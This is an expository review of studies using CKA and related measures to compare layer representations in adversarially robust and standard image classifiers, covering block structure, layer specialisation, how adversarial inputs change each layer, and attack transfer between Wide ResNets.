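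To confirm that the most extreme images caused the block, Nguyen and colleagues left them out of the CKA calculation. The block vanished in all three networks they examined when they left out the top 10%, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough. A yellow square in a linear CKA heatmap may therefore reflect how a network treats a small minority of images, while its layers arrange the rest quite differently. Other kernels also responded to these images, but the linear kernel produced especially strong blocks.

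Several changes to training also removed or weakened the block:

- Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened it.
- Penalising the first principal component whenever it explained more than 20% of a layer's variance eliminated it, with no loss of accuracy.
- Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of the network in random proportions, eliminated it at every size tested.
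- Starting from a network pretrained on other data made it fainter, as did training with smaller batches, although it remained visible in the largest networks.

These results show that a network can lose its block structure for reasons unrelated to adversarial attacks. Any training method that stops a few images from producing very large activations should remove the block structure, and adversarial training could be one such method.

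### Two meanings of "block structure"

Nguyen and colleagues use "block" to mean a long run of nearly identical layers that is driven by one dominant component and appears in networks that are large for their task. Papers on adversarial robustness use the term more loosely. Cianfarani and colleagues describe "high similarity between the layers comprising a block, and low similarity outside it", which covers both these long runs and the weaker tendency of layers to resemble others in the same stage. They cite the 2019 work of Kornblith and colleagues as an example, although the residual network in that work had only the weaker pattern.

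*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses "block structures" more broadly, to mean high similarity within layers and lower similarity between them. By that definition, nearly any network with distinct layers has a block structure.

Cianfarani and colleagues do recognise the difference at one point. In narrow standard networks, they found stronger blocks in heatmaps made with adversarial inputs than with clean ones, and they called this a different phenomenon from the one in large, well-trained networks.

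If adversarial training only prevented a dominant component from forming, the yellow square would darken and the heatmap would resemble that of a smaller standard network. Layers in different stages would not become more alike. If the heatmap also becomes brighter far from the diagonal, the absence of a dominant component cannot explain that change.

### The heatmaps of robust networks

Cianfarani and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet, ImageNette and the harder ImageWoof. They used a WRN-28-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50, which has about 120 layers by their count, with a budget of 4/255 for the ImageNet subsets. They trained the robust networks against a ten-step PGD attack under an ℓ∞ limit, but otherwise trained both kinds of network the same way. The main heatmaps use clean test images, so any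 difference between them comes from the networks' weights and not from an attack on the inputs.

On all three datasets, the standard network's heatmap had bright blocks near the diagonal and much lower similarity elsewhere. In the robust network's heatmap, the blocks lost their edges and the area outside them was brighter, meaning that layers were highly similar to others much farther away.

The preprint and the published paper differ on how completely the block structure disappears. The preprint says it "all but disappears" under robust training, which the published version changes to "significantly fades". The caption for the main heatmaps also changes, from describing the blocks as vanishing to describing them as diminished. The abstract of both versions still reports a "disappearance". The more cautious wording summarizes the main comparison better, since the blocks became gradually fainter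 as the budget increased.

It is less clear which kind of block the standard WRN-28-10 had. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found a block with a dominant first component in a 38-layer network of the same width, so a 28-layer network could well have one too. However, Cianfarani and colleagues did not report how much variance the first component explains in either of their networks, or repeat the heatmaps without the most extreme images. Both checks need only the stored activations. If the block in the standard network's heatmap disappeared without those images, its fading under adversarial training would partly reflect a change in how the network handles a few unusual images.

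The same checks would help explain the long-range similarity. If it comes from one high-variance component that all the layers share, removing that component should make distant layers differ again. One reason to suspect something like this is earlier work, cited in the published version, in which researchers made networks more robust by encouraging low-dimensional representations, which vary in only a few directions. Cianfarani and colleagues left open whether ordinary adversarial training has a similar effect.

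### Larger budgets and wider networks

Testing whether the size of the perturbations matters requires more than one robust network, so Cianfarani and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0 (standard training), 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. They repeated this at one, two, four and eight times the basic width, which gave 20 heatmaps.

As the budget grew, the blocks faded and then disappeared, while the similarity between distant layers increased. This gradual change is stronger evidence than the main comparison, because if an incidental feature of adversarial training were responsible, such as the random start of each attack, one would expect a jump between budgets of 0 and 2 and little change after that.

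Width had a much smaller effect. The blocks were slightly clearer in wider networks at small budgets, but this difference mostly disappeared at large budgets. An eightfold increase in width multiplies the number of weights by about 60, because the number of weights in a convolution grows with both its input and output channels. Even so, Cianfarani and colleagues saw no significant change in the robust heatmaps.

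The paper describes this result somewhat inconsistently. In the introduction, it describes reducing the width as having a similar effect to increasing the budget, but in the main text it describes the effect of width as marginal. The two effects may well have the same direction, but they differ greatly in size. At a budget of 8/255, a WRN-28-1 fits only about half of its training task and a WRN-28-8 fits nearly all of it, yet their heatmaps are similar, which complicates any explanation based on relative capacity alone.

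### Other training methods and corruptions

The pattern does not depend on the exact form of adversarial training. Cianfarani and colleagues trained two WRN-28-5 networks, one with PGD-based adversarial training and one with TRADES, and compared every layer of the first with every layer of the second. Layers at matching depths were similar, and so were many layers at quite different depths, the same long-range similarity seen in the heatmap of a single robust network.

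They also examined seven robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, which other researchers had trained with various methods, architectures and amounts of extra data. None had blocks as clear as those of a standard network. One was a WRN-70-16, which has 33 residual units instead of 12, and a standard network of that size would be likely to have a large block. These networks are probably the best evidence that the result does not depend on one laboratory's training procedure, but they differ in too many ways to show which features of their training matter.

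Networks that resist only common corruptions had representations closer to those of a standard network than adversarially robust networks did. These corruptions include changes in lighting and simulated weather, and no attacker chooses them to cause errors. Cianfarani and colleagues took several such networks from RobustBench, all of which did better than a standard network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the size of the change in representations depends on the strength of the threat model. This fits the results for different budgets, although networks trained for corruptions also differ from adversarially trained ones in their training data and methods.

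A later study of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention, suggests a similar conclusion. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer fine-tuned on blurred images with the original. It measures how much blurring an image changes the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from each network. The distributions of these changes are nearly identical, even though the fine-tuned network is more robust. This suggests that a network can become more resistant to blur without a large change in its features. However, the study compares clean and blurred versions of an image, not different layers, so it cannot confirm or refute the heatmap results.

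### Other measures and repeated training runs

Cianfarani and colleagues repeated the main comparison using SVCCA and orthogonal Procrustes. SVCCA took about 30 times as long to compute as CKA, and Procrustes about 10 times as long, so they used a smaller network, a ResNet-18. With all three measures, the layers of the robust network were more similar to one another than those of the standard network, and the pattern was clearest with CKA.

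The SVCCA result adds only a little support. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier tested how well each measure could match the layers of one ten-layer network with the corresponding layers of another with the same architecture but different random initial weights. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, and the better of two versions of SVCCA did so 15.1% of the time. A measure that cannot reliably identify the same layer in two similar networks may also miss real differences between layers.

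Agreement with Procrustes is stronger evidence, because Procrustes depends less on the largest components. However, by Cianfarani and colleagues' formula, Procrustes similarity runs from 0 to 2, while the colours in their heatmap run only from 0 to 1. They may have halved the scores before plotting. If they did not, every score above 1 has the same maximum brightness, and the heatmap makes the layers look more alike than they are.

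Cianfarani and colleagues trained standard and robust WRN-28-1 networks from three random starting points each and found that the CKA scores in the heatmaps had a small standard deviation across training runs. They also repeated the calculation for a WRN-28-10 three times, again with very little variation. But they used the same trained networks each time, so this only shows that the random choice of minibatches hardly affects the scores.

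The test with new training runs covers only the narrowest network, where variation is least likely to be a problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that the blocks in large standard networks changed in size and position between runs, so a WRN-28-10 could vary more than a WRN-28-1. The consistent results across datasets, budgets and the RobustBench networks make it unlikely that the overall contrast is due to chance, but they are weaker evidence for the finer details.

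### Results read from colours

Nearly all of these findings come from reading heatmaps by eye. Cianfarani and colleagues did not calculate a summary statistic for block strength or long-range similarity in the main comparison on three datasets, the grid of budgets and widths, TRADES, the other similarity measures, or the RobustBench networks. The repeated runs are a partial exception because they calculated a standard deviation for each pair of layers, but these values also appear as colours.

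This is a minor weakness for large contrasts, since readers can see without a statistic that a mostly dark heatmap has become mostly bright. It matters more for small effects, such as the slightly clearer blocks in wider networks, because readers cannot tell whether these effects are larger than the variation between training runs. Readers also cannot tell from colours alone whether similarity rises more between budgets of 2 and 4 or between 8 and 16.

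A simple way to measure block structure would be to compare the average CKA over pairs of layers in the same stage with the average over pairs in different stages. In a standard network with clear stages, the same-stage average would be much higher. If adversarial training has the effect that Cianfarani and colleagues describe, the two averages should move closer together as the perturbation budget increases, mainly because the cross-stage average rises. Calculating both for several training runs would give error bars. The results would still depend on the choice of layers, since counting normalisation and ReLU steps separately gives some parts of a network more weight than others.

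### Replications and newer architectures

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, independently reproduced the increase in cross-layer similarity. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using five-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. They used ordinary supervised training and two forms of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent related images similarly and unrelated images differently. In the basic form, the related images are two altered copies of the same picture, and the network learns without labels. The supervised form also treats images of the same class as related.

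Among the standard networks, the layers near the end were less similar to the rest of the network in the two methods that used labels than in contrastive learning without labels. Adversarial training increased the similarity between layers in all three methods, and larger budgets again produced more similarity between distant layers. The effect therefore does not require labels or a particular loss function. Like the original study, this one relies on visual inspection, and Ghofrani and colleagues cite the greater brightness of the plots as evidence.

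They also compared two ways to finish training the contrastive network. In one, they froze the adversarially trained layers and trained only a linear classifier on top. In the other, they continued adversarial training of the whole network, now with labels. The second network had noticeably more long-range similarity and was more accurate on both clean and adversarial inputs. Ghofrani and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to the greater similarity, but the experiment cannot support this, because the second network also learned from labels in all its layers. It does show that long-range similarity and clean accuracy can rise together.

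*Conserve-Update-Revise* offers weaker support. It proposes CURE, a method that updates only some of a network's weights during adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the CURE heatmap lies between those of standard and adversarial training. But these heatmaps compare clean with adversarial representations, so they don't directly test whether the layers become more alike on clean images.

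All heatmaps that directly compare the layers of a robust network on clean images come from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR or small subsets of ImageNet. Evidence from larger models is indirect. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) uses CKA to compare standard CLIP, a model that matches images with text and usually has a transformer as its image encoder, with two adversarially fine-tuned versions, FARE and TeCoA. The first unit of the robust versions was unlike any layer of the standard model. The standard model's early units were most similar to somewhat deeper units of the robust versions, roughly the third to the sixth.

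Robust units that all resemble the same part of the standard model may also resemble one another, but CKA guarantees this only when the scores are very high. A heatmap comparing two different models therefore does not replace one of the robust model alone. Cianfarani and colleagues used adversarial training from the beginning, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned its representations, so the changes from fine-tuning could be smaller or occur in different layers.

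A direct test on transformers would have to account for their residual connections, which Järve and colleagues warn may partly explain high CKA between the layers of a vision transformer. A standard transformer of the same design could serve as a baseline because it would have the same connections. Even then, a brighter heatmap for the robust model could mean either that its layers have learned similar features or that they add less to what the connections carry. Comparing the units' outputs before they are added to the residual connection would help distinguish these possibilities.

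## Whether similar layers are less specialised layers

From their heatmaps, Cianfarani and colleagues drew a conclusion about what the layers do. In a standard network, each layer resembles mainly its neighbours, which they took as the expected sign of specialisation, the degree to which different layers compute different things. They concluded that robust networks lack it. The argument has four steps:

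1. Distant layers of a robust network have high CKA.
2. Layers with high CKA do similar work.
3. The layers of a robust network are therefore less specialised.
4. The cause is a lower relative capacity, because resisting attacks is a harder task for a network of the same size.

The finding that distant layers have high CKA is well supported, at least for convolutional networks on small datasets. It holds across perturbation budgets, training methods and two other similarity measures. The inference that layers with similar activations perform similar functions is much weaker, and the capacity explanation is hard to reconcile with what happens in standard networks.

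### Similar activations and similar work

A layer's activations are the result of everything the network has computed up to that point, including the change made by the layer itself. In a residual network, this change is the $F(x_l)$ that unit $l$ adds to its input $x_l$. If the activations after two distant units arrange the images in nearly the same way, the units in between have changed that arrangement very little overall, but the changes $F$ that the two units make may still have nothing in common. Nguyen and colleagues found that layers computed nonlinear functions even inside the blocks of standard networks, where the activations are almost identical from layer to layer.

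A small change can also matter a great deal. Suppose the activations vary along a single direction, and a unit adds an entirely new feature that makes up a tenth of the resulting variance. The CKA between the unit's input and output is then 0.994. Later layers can amplify the new feature, and the final classifier may depend on it.

The four-image example used earlier to explain CKA shows that a linear classifier can perform differently on two very similar layers. At $a=3$, the two layers have a CKA of 0.99. Suppose that images 1 and 3 belong to one class and images 2 and 4 to the other. From the first layer, a linear classifier can label all four correctly using the second neuron. In the second layer, each class occupies two opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates the classes and the best linear classifier labels only three images correctly.

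### Probes, layer removal and effective rank

Linear probes on each layer would be a more direct test. If probe accuracy stays flat across a run of similar layers, as it did inside the blocks of standard networks, those layers add little that a linear classifier can use. If it rises, the layers make progress that their high CKA does not show. For a robust network, probe accuracy should be measured separately on clean and attacked images, since a layer could improve one and leave the other unchanged. The attack should target the probe together with the layers below it, because perturbations designed to fool the whole network may not fool the probe.

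Nguyen and colleagues trained probes before and after each residual addition, and found that the shortcuts were important for preserving the representations inside a block. The same comparison in a robust network would help show how much of the long-range similarity comes from the shortcuts.

Another test is to remove residual units while keeping their shortcuts. In the standard networks, the loss of accuracy seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was in that training run. For a robust network, one would have to rerun the attack on the shortened network, since perturbations made for the original could make the shortened one look more robust than it is. The test can also overstate a unit's importance. The later layers have never received activations without that unit's contribution, so accuracy may drop even if the contribution was redundant.

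A high CKA score implies less overlap between two layers when their effective rank is low. Effective rank is the approximate number of directions that carry most of a layer's variance. Two layers that each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions must share 90 of them to score 0.9. If a single direction dominates both layers, they can reach that score by sharing only that direction.

The preprint by Cianfarani and colleagues includes none of these tests, but one of its appendices has a related analysis. They split the sum in the numerator of CKA into pairs of images from the same class and pairs from different classes. With ten equal classes, only about a tenth of all pairs are from the same class. They plotted the same-class contribution for standard and robust networks on all three datasets and reported that it grows with depth, probably because images of the same class increasingly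 cluster together. If a robust network gradually groups images by class, its layers do different work at different depths, even if their CKA similarity is high. A probe would still be needed to test whether a classifier can use this grouping.

### Similar late layers in standard networks

In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) made a similar inference about networks that were not adversarially trained. They ranked training images by an estimate of how much each one helps the network classify correctly. They trained one ResNet-18 on a small set of the highest-ranked images and another on a larger set of the lowest-ranked ones, choosing the sizes so that both networks reached about 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers of the network trained on high-ranked images were more similar to one another than those of the other network. Liu and colleagues concluded that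 successive layers "contribute limited additional feature refinement".

As further evidence they used the participation ratio, a measure of effective rank:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. The ratio is 1 if one direction has all the variance, and equals the number of directions if they all have equal variance. In the last hidden layer, the ratio was 10.8 for the network trained on high-ranked images and 28.5 for the other. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 75.0 and 265.3.

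These numbers support the inference less than they seem to. A low participation ratio may explain the bright heatmap, since CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. The ratio also describes only one layer, so it doesn't measure what each successive layer adds. Probes or layer removal could test that, but Liu and colleagues used neither.

Their network with more similar late layers was also the less robust one. During a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images, it classified an average of 1.33 of the successive perturbed images correctly, compared with 3.85 for the other network. Cianfarani and colleagues found greater similarity between layers in more robust networks, so high CKA between layers can accompany either robustness or fragility.

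Järve and colleagues offer a measure that is closer to the usual meaning of specialisation. They score how detectable each sparse-autoencoder feature is in every layer of a vision transformer. For each pair of layers, they take the higher of two scores, one from applying the same autoencoder to both layers and one from matching the features of two separately trained autoencoders. They then convert a feature's scores into shares $P_l$ that add up to 1 across the $L$ layers, and calculate its localisation:

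$$1 + \frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P_l \log P_l$$

The result is 1 for a feature detectable in only one layer and 0 for a feature equally detectable in all layers. In a 12-layer transformer, a feature equally detectable in only three layers scores 0.56. Järve and colleagues used this measure to study ordinary training, but it would also work well for comparing standard and robust networks. Lower localisation of features in the robust network would be direct evidence that its layers are less specialised. One would have to repeat the comparison with several autoencoders to be sure.

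### Too much capacity or too little

Cianfarani and colleagues attribute the similarity between distant layers to lower relative capacity. A larger perturbation budget makes the task harder, so a network of fixed size has less capacity relative to the task. However, they also treat the high similarity as the sign that relative capacity has fallen, which makes the explanation circular unless capacity is measured separately.

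Robust accuracy on the training images is a rough measure of relative capacity. By that measure, a WRN-28-8 has far more relative capacity than a WRN-28-1, but their heatmaps are similar. If relative capacity determined how similar the layers are, making the network eight times wider should have undone at least part of the effect of the larger budget.

A further problem is that the relationship is reversed in standard networks, where many consecutive layers become similar when the network has too much capacity for its task. Liu and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since the set of high-ranked images was smaller and, by their account, easier.

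Treating the blocks and the long-range similarity as separate effects resolves part of the conflict. Lower relative capacity should make the blocks fade, as they do, but it does not explain why distant layers become more alike. Nguyen and colleagues trained smaller standard networks that had no blocks, yet their heatmaps were not uniformly bright.

The explanation could still hold if layers are similar when capacity is either very high or very low, and differ most somewhere in between. The small standard networks do not rule this out, because even a standard WRN-28-1 fits nearly all of its clean training images and so may never have been short of capacity. But there would have to be a reason why a shortage makes layers alike, and intuitively, a network with little capacity to spare has the most to gain from giving each layer a different job. Cianfarani and colleagues also describe the representations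 of robust networks as redundant and call the architectures "heavily over-parametrized", neither of which fits easily with a shortage.

An experiment without attacks could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a very narrow standard network on a task that is too hard for it, such as classifying images with partly random labels, so that it fits only about half of its training images. If distant layers became more alike, a shortage of capacity would be enough to cause the effect. If they did not, the demand for robustness would be the more likely cause. A robust network of any size has to stop small input changes from growing as they pass through its layers, which may limit how much each layer can change the representation of the images. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the perturbation budget matters so much and width so little.

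### Comparing responses to small changes

Ordinary CKA compares how two layers arrange different images. Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural frames*, instead examined how a layer responds to slight changes in a single image. They start with an image $x$ and apply a set of natural changes, such as a shift in hue or brightness, a small rotation or a slight crop. For each change $j$, they estimate how fast the activations of layer $i$ move as the change begins:

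$$v_j^{(i)} = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial t} F_{\le i}\big(f_j(t,x)\big)\right|_{t=0}$$

Here $F_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ layers of the network, and $f_j(t,x)$ is the image $x$ after change $j$ with strength $t$. The vectors for all the changes make up the neural frame of that layer. Kvinge and colleagues mostly used 19 changes. On average, these moved an image a distance of about 10 in pixel space, while the nearest other ImageNet image was about 82 away.

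Frame CKA applies CKA to these response vectors. The score is high if two layers respond to the changes in the same pattern, for instance if, in both layers, hue and brightness changes produce similar responses and rotation produces a different one.

Kvinge and colleagues calculated this measure for three ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 5, and one trained on heavily altered images. The layers of the robust network differed more from one another than those of the standard network, the opposite of what Cianfarani and colleagues found with ordinary CKA. Training on altered images had a weaker effect in the same direction. Kvinge and colleagues reported these results only as heatmaps, without summary numbers, and compared layers within only one robust network.

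Neural frames also provide some evidence on effective rank in robust networks. Kvinge and colleagues measured the stable rank of each frame,

$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of responses, in descending order. With 19 changes, the stable rank lies between 1 and 19. It is 1 if the layer responds to every change along the same direction. In a standard ResNet-18, it reached about 4 in an early layer and 3.5 in the last hidden layer by the end of training, so the network reduces the 19 changes to a few main directions.

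They then compared ResNet-50 networks with different adversarial training budgets on 40 ImageNet images. Larger budgets generally lowered the stable rank slightly for natural changes, mostly in the earlier layers, and raised it for random noise. A standard ResNet-50 quickly compresses noise into a few directions, whereas the early layers of a robust network keep more of the noise's directions distinct. Stable rank ignores the overall size of the responses, so a layer can keep many directions distinct while making all of them smaller. A higher stable rank therefore doesn't mean that the robust network is more sensitive to noise.

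The results show that adversarial training affects how layers process small changes, and that the effect depends on the kind of change. They do not include the effective rank across different images, which is needed to interpret the high CKA scores of robust networks.

### How both findings can hold

Two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For inputs spread between 0 and 10, $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x+0.1\sin(20x)$ never differ by more than 0.1, and their CKA is above 0.99. But the slope of $f$ is always 1, while the slope of $g$ swings between −1 and 3. Ordinary CKA compares values for inputs that are far apart, and frame CKA compares slopes. Distant layers of a robust network could therefore arrange pictures of dogs, trucks and ships in much the same way but respond differently when one of the pictures becomes darker or tilts slightly.

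The frame CKA result also counts against the simplest explanation of the bright heatmaps, which is that each robust layer mostly copies its input. If the layers did this, they would also preserve the responses to small changes, so frame CKA between them should be high.

The two studies used different networks, however. Kvinge and colleagues examined a network trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget, while Cianfarani and colleagues used smaller datasets and ℓ∞ budgets for their main comparison. Calculating both scores on the same weights would show whether both results hold for the same network.

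Earlier work with ordinary CKA found that layers differ less in vision transformers than in ResNets, but Kvinge and colleagues, using frame CKA, found greater differences between the layers of a vision transformer. The scale of the comparison can therefore also change which network appears more uniform when no adversarial training is involved.

Robust layers can be called less specialised only in a narrow sense. In the convolutional networks that Cianfarani and colleagues tested, the way images are arranged relative to one another is more similar between distant layers of a robust network than between distant layers of a standard one, at least along the directions with the most variance. It is still unclear whether those layers also perform more similar functions, and frame CKA results give some reason to doubt it.

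This matters for the design of robust networks because Cianfarani and colleagues recommend training methods that make the layers more different from one another. Davari and colleagues showed that optimization can change CKA scores while leaving a network's behaviour almost the same. Penalising high CKA between layers, an obvious way to follow the recommendation, might therefore lower the scores without making the layers any more specialised.

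## How adversarial inputs change each layer

The heatmaps of robust networks described so far were made from clean images, so they don't show what happens inside a network during an attack. To find out, Cianfarani and colleagues ran clean test images and adversarial versions of the same images through a network, then compared the two sets of activations layer by layer.

Let $X_l$ be the activations of layer $l$ on the clean images and $\tilde{X}_l$ its activations on the adversarial versions, in the same order. The score for that layer is $\mathrm{CKA}(X_l, \tilde{X}_l)$. Both matrices come from the same layer of the same network, so apart from estimation error, only the attack can lower the score below 1. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, twice as many as in training. It was optimized to raise the loss at the network's output, not to disturb any particular layer's activations.

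CKA misses some kinds of damage because it falls only when an attack changes how the images' activations are arranged relative to one another. It subtracts each neuron's mean, so an attack that moved every image's activations by the same amount in the same direction would leave the score at 1. Reflections don't affect it either, so in a problem with two equally common classes, an attack could replace every centred activation with its negative and make a linear classifier wrong on every image it had classified correctly, and CKA would still be 1.

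### Similarity by depth

In standard networks, the score starts high and falls to nearly zero by the last layers. On ImageNette and ImageWoof, it stays high for up to the first third of the network. In robust networks, it stays high until about the last ten layers. In a WRN-28-10, those layers would be roughly the final residual unit of twelve and the normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps after it.

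Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer's clean representation with the adversarial representations of all the other layers. In the later layers of a standard network, the adversarial representations didn't resemble the clean representation of any layer. So the attack doesn't just delay processing by a few layers, which would make the adversarial representations resemble clean ones from slightly earlier layers.

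The attack can succeed even when the CKA score is high. It makes the robust WRN-28-10 misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly, yet the network's representations of the clean and adversarial images remain similar through most of its layers. An image close to a decision boundary only has to move a short way to cross it, and short movements barely change CKA, especially along directions with little variance.

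Wider robust networks separate clean and adversarial images more than narrow ones do. Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network represent the two kinds of input differently. The greater separation does not obviously reduce accuracy. At each of the four widths they plotted (1, 2, 5 and 8 times the basic width), the attack lowers test accuracy by 39 to 41 points, and the widest of these networks has the highest robust accuracy.

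### Whether early layers resist attacks

Cianfarani and colleagues concluded from the high early scores that the early layers of even a standard network are robust to adversarial perturbations, but those scores would be high almost regardless of what the layers did, because the clean and adversarial inputs are so similar. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value changes by at most 8 levels, while the values in CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of roughly 63 levels. The perturbation therefore has less than 2% of the variance of the images. If it were spread over many directions unrelated to the images, the CKA between clean and adversarial pixels would be above 0.99 before the network processed them. The perturbations for ImageNette and ImageWoof were only half as large, which may partly explain why the early layers looked so stable on those datasets.

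A simple model shows how misleading the flat part of the curve can be. Suppose that the clean activations vary along one direction with variance 1, and that the attack adds unrelated variation of size $r$ along another direction. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^4}}$$

Let $r$ start at 0.125, about the ratio of 8 levels to 63, and let each of twelve residual units increase it by 30%.

| Units passed | Size of the attack's effect ($r$) | CKA |
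|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

The score stays near 1 for the first third of the network and then falls sharply, much as it does in real standard networks. Yet all twelve units amplify the attack equally, so the first four are no more robust than the last four. If each unit increased $r$ by only 10%, the score would still be 0.99 after the twelfth. Adversarial training could therefore change the early layers a great deal while the standard and robust curves still look the same at that depth.

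The difference in later layers is more informative because both networks receive perturbations of the same maximum size. By the middle layers, the standard network, but not the robust one, has amplified the attack enough to rearrange the images' representations. Locating the amplification would require measuring how far each image's representation moves at each layer, relative to the usual distance between two images' representations there. The growth of that ratio from one layer to the next would show how much each layer adds. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size would separate the effect of the attack's direction from the effect of its size.

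Another option is the correction by Cui and colleagues, which subtracts the similarity inherited from the input images. Here it would use the clean pixels for the clean representation and the adversarial pixels for the adversarial one. If the corrected score stayed high in the early layers, the structure those layers add to the images would itself withstand the attack, whereas a drop would mean that the original score was high mostly because the inputs were similar. The correction helped mainly in the shallower half of a network, where this question arises, but Cianfarani and colleagues did not apply it.

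### Other attacks and threat models

In the published version of the paper, Cianfarani and colleagues repeated the comparison with two attacks besides PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss, and auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The heatmaps comparing clean and adversarial representations showed a similar trend with all three attacks, and any differences were probably due to attack strength.

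The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the details of PGD, but all three attacks follow the gradient of the loss at the output. An attacker could instead try to change the activations of an early layer as much as possible, which would be a much harder test of whether that layer is robust.

The result also held for most of the other threat models. Cianfarani and colleagues attacked each robust network with the kind of perturbation it had trained on. The clean and adversarial representations were closely aligned for the ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG and Gabor networks, but not for the network trained on simulated snow. The researchers did not explain the exception. Snow may differ because it covers parts of the picture, making the inputs themselves less alike.

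The snow network nevertheless keeps 67% accuracy under its own attack, a drop of 23 points, compared with 40 for the ℓ∞ network. A network can therefore represent clean and adversarial images quite differently and still classify most of the adversarial ones correctly. The smaller drop doesn't establish that the snow network is more robust in general, because the attacks may not be equally strong.

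### Heatmaps made from adversarial images

Cianfarani and colleagues also compared the layers within a single network using only adversarial images. In standard networks, even a WRN-28-1, the resulting heatmaps had much sharper blocks than those made with clean images. Layers that were already dissimilar on clean images became more dissimilar, while layers within a block remained similar. The researchers inferred that the representation of adversarial images changes most between blocks. In robust networks, the heatmaps for clean and adversarial images looked much the same.

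Nguyen and colleagues associated block structure with excess capacity, which a narrow network doesn't have. But the attack might produce blocks in a similar way, by pushing activations along one high-variance direction that neighbouring layers share. Comparing the first principal component's share of the variance on clean and adversarial images would test this. If the share rose sharply in the layers that form the new blocks, those blocks would reflect a dominant component created by the attack.

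### Similarity near the output

Ghofrani and colleagues made the same comparison for supervised learning and for contrastive learning with and without labels. In all three standard networks, clean and adversarial representations became less similar towards the output. Adversarial training made them much more similar, and larger training budgets increased the similarity further, especially in the later layers.

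Contrastive learning without labels was the exception. In the version with frozen layers and a linear classifier on top, the similarity between clean and adversarial representations dipped in the middle layers. This network was also much less robust, classifying 11.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 32.5% for the supervised network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 7.8% and 14.8%. Continuing the adversarial training on the whole network with labels reduced the dip and improved robustness. Ghofrani and colleagues concluded that greater similarity improves robustness, particularly near the end of the network.

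The evidence shows only that the similarity is correlated with robustness. The experiments changed the similarity by changing the training method or the perturbation budget, and both can affect robustness in other ways.

Near the output, the link between stable representations and stable predictions also holds partly by definition. The class scores are a linear function of the last hidden layer, so an attack can't change a prediction without changing that layer. A network whose last hidden layer changes little under attack will therefore keep most of its predictions.

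Two results from Cianfarani and colleagues don't fit the general claim. In wider robust networks, clean and adversarial representations are less similar, but robust accuracy is higher. The snow network keeps most of its accuracy even though its representations visibly change.

Measured stability also depends on the choice of attack. Ghofrani and colleagues tested the frozen contrastive network with a second attack that targeted the main network's contrastive loss and ignored the classifier. At the same budget, the network classified 65.9% of these images correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 70.1%. It had learned to resist the attack it trained on, but an attack on the classifier's loss could still find changes that caused misclassification.

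To test whether similarity between clean and adversarial activations improves robustness, one could keep the training method and budget fixed and add a penalty on the distance between those activations at a single layer. If similarity and robust accuracy under a strong attack both rose, that would support a causal effect. TRADES already has a similar penalty, but it applies to the final predictions, so it doesn't test whether similarity in a hidden layer matters. The penalty should act directly on the activations rather than on their CKA score, because CKA is easy to manipulate.

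### Attacks transferred between networks

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can build adversarial images on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Cianfarani and colleagues measured transfer between six Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, three robust and three standard, at widths of 1, 5 and 10. The table gives the percentage of images that each target still classifies correctly. The clean accuracies in the top row come from their separate comparison of network widths.

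| Attack made on | Robust, width 1 | Robust, width 5 | Robust, width 10 | Standard, width 1 | Standard, width 5 | Standard, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82 | 86 | 88 | 91 | 95 | 95 |
| Robust, width 1 | 38 | 67 | 71 | 59 | 68 | 69 |
| Robust, width 5 | 66 | 41 | 67 | 75 | 79 | 78 |
| Robust, width 10 | 64 | 63 | 43 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Standard, width 1 | 81 | 85 | 97 | 0 | 11 | 15 |
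| Standard, width 5 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Standard, width 10 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 15 | 4 | 0 |

(The 97 is probably a misprint for 87, since it is nine points higher than that network's clean accuracy.)

Attacks transfer almost completely between standard networks. Attacks made on the standard WRN-28-10 leave the two narrower standard networks with 15% and 4% accuracy, but attacks made on the robust WRN-28-10 leave the standard network of the same size with 79% accuracy.

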